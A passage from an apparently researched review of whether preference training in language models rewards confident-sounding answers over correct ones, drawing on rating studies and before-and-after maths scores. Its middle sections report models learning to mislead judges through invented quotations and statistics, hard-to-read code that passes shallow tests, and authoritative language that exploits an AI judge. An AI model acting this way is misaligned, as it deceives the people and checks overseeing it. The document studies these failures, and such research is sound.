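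A calculator also doesn't help with an error in the reasoning unless the reader knows what to calculate. A reader can use one to confirm that √7 is not 3, but only after deciding to test that step of GPT-4's argument. It can't show whether a word problem called for multiplying or dividing two numbers.

The calculator objection therefore shows that false approval rates combine two kinds of failure. Nearly all adults can add a column of digits, so when they approve a wrong sum, they probably had too little time, no suitable tool, or no reason to suspect a mistake. Better working conditions should prevent most of these errors. But a participant who can't follow a proof in group theory may misjudge it however long they have, and needs more training or a more expert colleague.

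Zhou and colleagues report no comparison between people with and without calculators, or with more and less time, so their results can't show how much of the false approval came from working conditions. An experiment could measure this by giving randomly assigned groups the same wrong sums but different tools and time limits. If the group with a suitable calculator caught nearly every error, that would refute the claim that people can't correct wrong sums. It would also raise the question of why developers should pay people to check sums with a calculator when a program can compare the model's answer with the correct total.

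## Choosing between two answers: votes on maths questions and the pull of a confident tone

Choosing between two answers should be easier than judging one alone, which is what people did in the 2024 reliability study, because two different totals cannot both be right. The best evidence on how well people choose between maths answers comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed votes cast between April and July 2025.

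### How often voters picked the right answer

The dataset contains 135,634 votes on 53 models. Visitors could vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, and they chose one of the last two options 27.5% of the time. The mathematics category held 8,035 prompts, but many had no definite answer, so Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 that did. Because they had no answer key, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each judge whether the two answers were correct, and kept the 2,143 cases in which the two judges agreed.

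Both answers were correct in 67% of these cases, only one was correct in 23%, and both were wrong in about 10%. Where only one answer was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. That figure is based on roughly 490 votes, so its margin of error is about ±4 percentage points. Voters chose the wrong answer on problems with complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

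Jung and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. If they left ties out, voters chose the wrong answer 26% of the time. If they counted ties as failures to pick the correct answer, voters who chose one of the two answers were right more than 74% of the time. For example, if half of the remaining 26% were ties, those voters were right 85% of the time (74 out of 87).

Relying on AI judges could make voters look either less or more accurate than they were. When both judges made the same mistake, a voter who chose correctly could count as wrong. But the researchers also dropped 630 cases because the judges disagreed. These probably included some of the hardest problems, where voters may have done worse. The judges also assessed whether each response gave a correct mathematical answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning may well have passed.

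LMArena's visitors also differ from paid raters. They ask their own questions, and some already know the answer. The dataset includes 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", which people ask to test a model. Paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, but they have instructions and a reason to take care.

The 74% is therefore a rough estimate, but it is far above the 50% expected by chance. People choosing between a right and a wrong maths answer usually choose the right one.

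### What decides the vote when both answers are right

Both answers were correct in 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. These votes make up about 38% of all cases, while cases with exactly one correct answer make up 23%. Even if voters picked a winner in every case with one correct answer, at most about 38% of the votes with a winner (23 out of 61) could have rewarded a right answer over a wrong one. Voters must have based the rest on something else, and the share of such votes will grow as models make fewer mistakes.

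Some of these choices are probably arbitrary. The dataset includes more than 1,000 prompts that are just a greeting, such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner for 79% of them even though the replies were often nearly the same.

Style may explain other votes. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to identify six traits of mathematical explanations: conciseness, elaboration, clear structure, step-by-step derivation, careful treatment of assumptions, and engagement with the user. When voters chose between two correct answers, the answers shared fewer traits than randomly paired answers did, with an average overlap of 0.3 instead of 0.5 (1 means identical sets of traits). Half of the winning answers were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a clear structure. These percentages can't show that any trait helped an answer win without the matching figures for losing answers. But conciseness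 and elaboration are close to opposites, so voters on maths questions seem unlikely to all prefer one kind of explanation.

A model can also do well on both accuracy and style. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Jung and colleagues attribute this partly to its mix of concise answers, clear structure and full derivations, but the model also ranked fourth for accuracy.

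In newer votes on all kinds of questions, longer answers won much more often. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the assistants' answers. They discarded votes from anyone who had not had time to read both answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when the lengths were nearly equal and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

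Longer answers may have won because they were complete, rather than because people like padding. Some of the assistants gave very short answers, and 21% of the lowest-rated assistant's answers were under 150 characters. Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of length, lists, headings and bold text together, allowing for which model wrote each answer. Lists and bold text had clearer effects than length, whose effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a second round of voting on retrained models, length had a clear effect and bold text had none. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so it's hard to tell which feature people like.

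The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, placed eighth out of ten with voters. This may not mean that voters preferred fluency to correctness, because only about 12% of the visitors' questions concerned mathematics. The model also used up its length limit on hidden reasoning in 8.6% of its answers, and the website had to prompt it for a final answer.

A much larger set of votes suggests that formatting and length have modest effects. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. They estimated the effects of many features together and allowed for differences between models. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher if it had one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more bold text than its rival, and 8% higher if it was one standard deviation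 longer. In an otherwise even contest, these effects would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 52% respectively. Among the 1,472 votes on mathematics prompts, no formatting feature had a clear association with winning, though a modest association could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether adjusting for formatting made the ranking of models a better guide to their abilities. The adjusted ranking matched none of seven capability benchmarks better than the raw one did, although the differences were within the margin of error. If formatting were only a distraction, the adjustment should have helped. Another explanation is that better models may lay out their answers more clearly. The researchers write that telling these explanations apart would require varying the presentation while keeping the content the same.

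### Assertive and hesitant answers

An earlier study came closer to doing this for tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions about how to write. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more made the language simpler or more complex, and a baseline version had no instruction. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and giving how-to advice. None of these tasks tested arithmetic, so the study can show how tone affects whether people detect factual errors, but not whether they detect wrong sums.

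Crowdworkers checked each answer for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but the pay left little time for this. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the study's experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would have less than three minutes to read the prompt and check both answers. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

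| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. They found errors in one in 45 assertive answers, while the researchers found them in one in four. Judging by the crowdworkers' marks, assertive answers were the most accurate and hesitant ones the least, but the researchers found the opposite.

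Hosking and colleagues' figures are less exact than they look. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five versions, each percentage comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also concede that their own judgements are not strictly unbiased. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. The evidence that people overlook errors in assertive answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that such answers contain more errors.

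Other crowdworkers rated the answers for assertiveness and overall quality, and the ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone earns higher scores, because good answers may sound more assured. The hesitant instruction also made some answers worse, so raters could fairly mark them down. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about the drink and explained how to make regular gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

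Another experiment in the same paper is a better guide to how much raters care about accuracy. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in ordinary answers, and a different group rated the answers' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the ratings, but by much less than refusals did. Since crowdworkers miss many factual errors, some of this difference may come from errors that nobody noticed rather than ones that people noticed and forgave.

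Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at similar quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. They mainly compared Llama 2 with Cohere's Command, which was also trained on preference scores, though by a different method. A fair test would train the same starting model in different ways, as the experiments in the next section do.

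People may dislike doubt more than they like a show of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how models express uncertainty, analyses several datasets used to train a reward model. Hedged wording, such as "I think it's", was slightly more common in rejected answers (5.0%) than in chosen ones (4.5%), but so was emphatic wording, such as "I'm certain" (2.9% against 2.7%). In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements to both.

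This matters for arithmetic because models usually state wrong answers plainly, and a plain statement such as "17 × 24 = 398" sounds confident even without emphatic wording. In another experiment in the same study, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answers, then decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

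However, people don't always dislike doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that Xu and colleagues found users trusted a system more, and were more satisfied with it, when it expressed uncertainty appropriately than when it sounded overconfident. Raters might accept a hedge if it told them something useful, such as which step of a calculation to check.

### Why bias does more damage than carelessness

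Careless voters and voters swayed by tone both make mistakes, but their mistakes affect a reward model differently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if raters prefer the correct answer with probability p, the gap between its reward and the wrong answer's reward is

ln(p / (1 − p))

For the 74% in the LMArena data, the gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 in favour of the correct answer. Random mistakes could produce this figure even if most voters were very good judges. Suppose that 60% of votes come from people who pick the correct answer nine times in ten, and the other 40% are coin tosses. The overall rate is then

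0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

If every vote had been careful, the gap would have been ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. The coin tosses halve the gap but can't reverse it, because a coin toss favours neither answer.

Suppose the wrong answer sounds more confident and raters choose the correct one only 40% of the time. The gap is then ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the reward model gives the wrong answer the higher score. Collecting more votes narrows the estimate around −0.41, which doesn't correct the error. The table shows the range in which the estimated gap would fall 95% of the time, assuming independent votes.

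| Number of votes | Raters pick the correct answer 74% of the time | Raters pick the correct answer 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 to 1.49 | −0.81 to −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 to 1.19 | −0.53 to −0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 to 1.09 | −0.45 to −0.37 |

Majority voting has the same limitation. If five people vote independently and each picks the correct answer 74% of the time, the majority is right 89% of the time. If each picks it 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A developer who hires more raters to improve accuracy will therefore reduce random error, but the majority will be wrong more often on questions that most raters get wrong.

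To lower the share of voters who choose the correct answer from 74% to the invented 40%, a confident tone would have to multiply the odds of choosing the wrong answer by about 4.3. None of these studies measured the effect of tone on votes about mathematics, but the RSI Arena results on length offer a rough comparison. The 72% win rate for longer answers is equivalent to odds of about 2.6 to 1. If a wrong answer to a maths question gained that much from being longer, voters would still pick the correct one slightly more than half the time. The 81% win rate for the largest differences in length is equivalent to odds of about 4.3 to 1, just enough to bring the share down to 40%.

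These comparisons probably overstate the danger, since longer answers in RSI Arena often came from better models. The smaller effects in the Compar:IA data would barely change the result. A reversal across all maths questions therefore looks unlikely, but an average can't rule out a reversal on some of them. If voters picked the correct answer 82.5% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, the overall rate would still be 74%. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to score correct answers higher in general but wrong answers higher on that last fifth. Jung and colleagues did not compare voters' accuracy on questions where the wrong answer sounded more confident with their accuracy on the others.

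### Do reward models prefer confident mistakes?

The missing experiment is much cheaper to run on reward models than on people. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They changed only the wording around each answer. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

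All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Developers should want the opposite, because a hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models more often scored a confident wrong answer above it, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar bias with explicit confidence scores. Given the same answer with different confidence scores, reward models favoured the version with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected that answer.

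Trying to remove a bias from a reward model can reverse it. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct answers to GSM8K problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at ordinary length, but it favoured the right ones once they were padded. Several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, were more likely to favour a shorter wrong answer over a correct one when the correct one was padded.

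A reward model may exaggerate a small human bias or have one that its raters never had. The raters in *Relying on the Unreliable* were only slightly less likely to choose hedged text. The reward model trained on their choices gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86, which is a very large difference if the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Part of that difference may be an artefact of scoring opening phrases with no answer attached.

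The claim that preference feedback rewards fluency over correctness is therefore partly measured and partly inferred. Studies have shown that people miss more factual errors in assertive prose, and that reward models penalise doubt even when the answer is right. These results suggest but do not establish that human raters would choose a confident wrong sum over a hesitant right one, and the LMArena votes are evidence against this as a general rule. Style can most easily decide a vote when both answers are correct, in which case the vote does not reward a mistake.

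## Training a model against hurried judges, and a replication that disagreed

Votes and ratings show which answers people favour, but not how training on those judgements changes a model. Wen and colleagues tested this directly. They trained language models on rewards that imitate the judgements of hurried people, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. People approved more of the answers given after training, although the models were right no more often. Researchers often cite the experiment, published at ICLR 2025, as evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. When another team repeated part of it with several changes to the set-up, training made the model more accurate.

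### Two tasks and a stand-in for the judge

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model received a question and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer, and the wrong option was the incorrect answer with the most votes. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

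Wen and colleagues kept true correctness, the verdict of a hurried person and the training reward apart. The training reward, which imitates human verdicts, took three forms:

- For reading questions, one reward model learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on answers to questions of this kind.
- A general reward model, also for reading questions, learned from 38,716 votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena.
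- For programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. They chose the two-test rule after a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's correlation with the judges' verdicts was later found to be 0.59, almost as high as the judges' correlation with one another (0.63).

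Wen and colleagues started with two small models. They tuned Llama 2 7B on examples of human arguments for the reading task, and Deepseek-Coder-7B on correct programs for the coding task.

### What the judges approved

The judges were more skilled and better paid than the crowdworkers in most studies of this kind. The reading judges were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The programming judges were ten students who knew Python well. A trial round had removed people who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything. A reading judge earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. A programming judge could earn $1 to $9, depending on whether the verdict was right and how confident the judge was.

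Judges on the reading task had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. At 250 words a minute, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could only search it for the relevant part. Judges on the programming task had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests. Judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. The table shows the results for 250 questions in each set-up.

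| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programs, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, reports a drop of 1.8 points under the general reward model, which could easily be chance in a sample this small. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

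Before the model was trained, the reading judges were wrong 42.9% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing between the two options. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they did worse than random guessing.

Most judges contributed to the increase, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of judges in the two reading set-ups, and for 90% (nine of the ten) in programming. The judges did not get lazier either. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

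As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than under the imitation rewards. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in false approval.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

The untrained reading model's errors were often easy to spot. Its argument might start out supporting answer A and end up supporting answer B, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model's arguments consistently supported one answer, using selected or invented quotations. One argument included invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

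The trained programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on running tests. Many wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote. One passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The judge approved the trained model's program but spotted the error in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear.

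Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that uses a model's internal activity could catch such answers automatically. The detector had almost perfectly identified programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

All of this can happen without a reward for misleading people, because the solution formula in the first section multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a model gives right answers 50% of the time, answers with a visible mistake 40% of the time, and answers with a hidden mistake 10% of the time. Judges approve 70% of right answers, 70% of hidden mistakes and 30% of visible ones. The approval rate serves as the reward, and β = 0.2. Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of right answers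 and hidden mistakes by exp(0.7/0.2), or about 33, and that of visible mistakes by exp(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5.

| | Right answers | All answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 54% | 38% |
| After training, if the model can learn to be right | 76% | 67% | 56% |
| After training, if it can't | 50% | 63% | 56% |

In the last row, the model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training can only replace visible mistakes with hidden ones. False approval rises by the same amount in both cases, because a model that stops making obvious mistakes is left with the subtle ones. False approval can therefore rise even when accuracy improves a lot. The results of Wen and colleagues look like the last row, which raises the question of why their models did not learn to answer correctly.

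### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports a rerun of the reading task by three researchers who had planned to build on the experiment. Their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that the original team had released chose B for 88.5% of questions.

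The program that prepared the training data had cut each prompt to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the length of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the cut passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could not check whether a quotation was real.

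Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model in the set-up with the general reward model. When they used the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 7B with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended at about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original.

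Some of this gain may come from better formatting, because early in training some answers ran out of space before they reached a choice. Guessing alone would score about 50% if every answer were complete, and the critique gives the starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another. But better formatting can't raise accuracy 20 points above guessing, so the model must also have learned to use the passage.

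Another run kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortened passages and a reward model that was not given the story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while the original decline depended on the older model, the older prompts or both. Chandna and colleagues say a tight computing budget kept them from testing those two changes separately.

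The new prompts also made the judge's task easier. They describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story, and they include an instruction to give wrong answers a low score. Fabricated quotations were one of the main tactics in the original experiment, so the checker alone might have removed much of the incentive to invent them.

The replication also covers only one of the three set-ups, and no people judged the new model's answers. The model still got 30% of questions wrong, and those wrong answers may have been just as convincing as before. The middle row of the table above shows how both could be true.

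### Were the gaps deliberate?

The original team replied that the missing information was part of the design. Real judges don't have time to check every claim against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates them. The team also said that training software commonly cuts long prompts, and that many companies can't afford to train on very long texts, even if the leading laboratories can.

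The first part of the reply is partly convincing. A judge with three minutes will miss things, and a reward model trained on that judge's verdicts will miss them too. But the judges in the experiment could look up quotations in the passage on screen, which the reward model could not do. The task-specific reward model was also trained on data from people who had no time limit, so it imitates judges without access to the story rather than judges in a hurry. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, those earlier judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

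The reply doesn't justify cutting the passage for the model being trained. The experiment could have simulated hurried judges by making the reward less reliable, without removing the answer from the text the model reads. Cutting the passage turned a rater problem into something close to a capability failure, in the first section's terms, and the experiment could no longer distinguish the two. Correctness did improve in the control run, which rewarded true correctness. If that run used the same cut passages, the model could still learn something from them, which weakens this objection a little.

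Chandna and colleagues also complain that none of this appears in the paper. That is slightly unfair, since a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But a reader would still have no way of knowing that the model received only a fragment.

### Programs and sums

Programming is the closer of the two tasks to arithmetic. A machine can check whether a program is right, and a judge usually tests it on only a few cases, much as a rater might check only the last digit of a long sum.

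The programming result is also better supported. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain that model, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. One would also expect a model rewarded for passing a judge's simple tests to write wrong programs that pass them.

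This reward, however, is a rule that the researchers wrote, not preference feedback. It never ranks a wrong program above a right one, because a right program also passes the two easiest tests, but it gives some wrong programs the full reward. Training on such a reward removes the errors that quick checks catch. Other errors, such as a missed carry in the middle of a long sum, remain but do not become more common relative to the right answer.

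The claim that preference training entrenches errors can therefore mean two things. The weaker claim is that errors survive where judges don't check, and the remaining mistakes become harder to find. The programming experiment supports this, though it had only ten judges and there is no published replication of the human part. The stronger claim is that training makes a model wrong more often, which Wen and colleagues did not show. That would require judges to prefer the wrong answer, as they might when it sounds more assured. The reading experiment adds little to either claim about ordinary RLHF, because the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

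*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading half-truths also became more frequent. These are measures of language, so they don't show whether a model's calculations got worse.

### The same test on mathematics, with an AI judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to addressing mathematical errors, though its judge was a language model. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the AIME competition. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the main part of the reward. The researchers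 had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

The judge got about 67% of the problems right when solving them itself, and the model started training slightly below that. Training raised the model's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, so it learned a good deal of mathematics from a judge that it came to outperform. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to influence the judge by other means, including authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and the judge's checks became shorter and more superficial. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, a setup closer to preference feedback.

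The decline would be hard to avoid in practice, because a developer would need an answer key to know when to stop training, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the judge. Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to act as a critic, arguing in a limited number of words that a solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. Without the word limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

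In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 steps of training on a fallible AI judge's verdicts raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy reached 75.5% with a simpler version of the judge, 76.9% with the answer key, and 72.8% with random rewards. This is strong evidence that training on the verdicts of a judge without an answer key can correct mathematical errors. It is consistent with the DeepMind result, in which accuracy also rose at first, and 100 steps may be too few for a decline to appear.

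Human judges could do better or worse than these models. They would probably notice some tricks that fool a language model, but a person paid for three minutes' work can't check every line of a long solution. If the reward model reproduced that weakness, the model being trained would learn to exploit it too.

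## Maths scores before and after preference training

A few developers have published a model's maths scores from before and after preference training. These scores show more directly than votes or ratings whether the training changes how often a model answers correctly. The results vary widely, mostly depending on who or what decided which answer was better.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. Scores on the maths exams moved in both directions:

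| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| AMC 10 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% |

The exams are short, so a few answers can change a score a lot. The rise from 20% to 32% on AMC 12, a 25-question competition for school pupils, is three more correct answers. The percentages in the table fit exams of 25 to 58 questions. If those lengths are right, the two versions of GPT-4 each answered 142 of the 233 maths questions correctly.

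According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI tuned the model on demonstrations before using people's rankings, so the comparison measures both stages together, and a gain from one could have offset a loss from the other. OpenAI also did not disclose the make-up of its training data. If few of the rankings concerned maths, the result is weak evidence of whether raters could teach the model maths.

Raters may have had little to add on easy problems. OpenAI had mixed part of the GSM8K training set into GPT-4's pretraining data, and the base model scored 92.0% on the benchmark's school-level test problems when given worked examples in the prompt. But RLHF did not get rid of elementary errors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in other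 areas.

### More confident than accurate

RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The two matched closely for the base model and much less well after RLHF. This test measures the model's internal probabilities, not how assertive its prose sounds.

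OpenAI doesn't explain the loss of calibration, but the solution formula in the first section suggests how it could happen. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. A reward model then scores one of the answers higher, by as much as if raters had preferred it by 3 to 1. With β = ¼, training multiplies that answer's odds by 3⁴ = 81, which raises its probability to at least 98%, whichever answer it was. If the reward model scores the right answer higher on three-quarters of such questions, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. The model is then more accurate but worse calibrated, because it gives its preferred answers a probability of at least 98% when only 75% of them are right.

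Overconfidence is a real problem in arithmetic. If a model is almost certain of every answer, users can't use its confidence to decide which sums to recheck. With a well-calibrated model, they could recheck only the sums with low confidence.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 report for the claim that RLHF harms calibration, so it adds no independent evidence. It does point to other possible causes of poor calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing, and instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

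### When people label maths answers

The Chinese technology company Kuaishou collected human labels specifically on maths answers. In *KwaiYiiMath*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2023) first tuned a model with 13 billion parameters on worked solutions. They then generated several answers to each question and sorted them into good and bad with help from human annotators. They used the resulting pairs for both RLHF and DPO.

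Scores rose slightly on all three tests. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 72.33% to 73.31%, or 13 more correct answers out of 1,319. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary school problems, it went from 85.33% to 85.83%. On the company's own test of 188 questions, it went from 73.40% to 74.47%, or two more correct answers.

Gains this small could easily be due to chance. They are also the best results from several preference-training experiments, and picking the best run would produce an apparent gain even if the training did nothing. But the starting model had already learned from solutions whose calculations a program had checked, so the remaining errors may have been unusually hard to correct.

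It's also unclear how much these labels resemble ordinary preference feedback, since sorting answers into good and bad is closer to marking homework than to picking a favourite. Fu and colleagues don't detail how they collected the feedback, so the annotators may or may not have worked from an answer key.

### Large gains from pairs that nobody judged

Preference training helped Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage for two "Think" models, which write long reasoning before they answer. Both models went through instruction tuning, then DPO on pairs of answers, then RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH (a large set of competition problems), two years of the AIME competition, and OMEGA, a harder set of maths problems.

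| Test and model size | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 32B | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2024, 32B | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025, 32B | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| OMEGA, 32B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| MATH, 7B | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025, 7B | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| OMEGA, 7B | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |

DPO raised seven of the eight scores, by 0.3 to 5.1 points, and lowered the small model's MATH score by 2.0. On average across the table, DPO added 2.5 points and RLVR added another 1.8. The developers then continued RLVR on the larger model for about three times as many steps, which brought its AIME 2025 score to 78.1. They stopped because they ran out of computing power, not because the model had stopped improving. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports notable gains from RLVR on the previous generation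 of models.

The DPO gains on AIME are too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. The developers had the models attempt each problem 32 times, and AIME 2024 scores typically varied by about half a point from one evaluation to the next. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the size of the gain might differ on another set.

These results show that training on comparisons can improve mathematical reasoning, but not that human preferences can, because the developers didn't ask raters to choose between answers. Instead, they paired a reasoning trace from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, as the preferred answer with a rejected answer designed to be clearly worse. About 19,000 of the prompts were maths problems.

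The developers had first tried training Olmo to imitate Qwen's answers, which made it worse. Training on the same answers helped when they were paired with poor ones. According to *Olmo 3*, the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. Imitation trains a model to reproduce everything in an answer, including its faults, while DPO trains it to favour whatever distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. A model that already matches its teacher can therefore still learn from the differences between that teacher's answers and a weaker model's.

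Later in training, the larger model's preference score fell while its AIME maths scores kept rising. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which chat answer is better, rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after RLVR and to 69.1 after the longer run.

### The same format with a different judge

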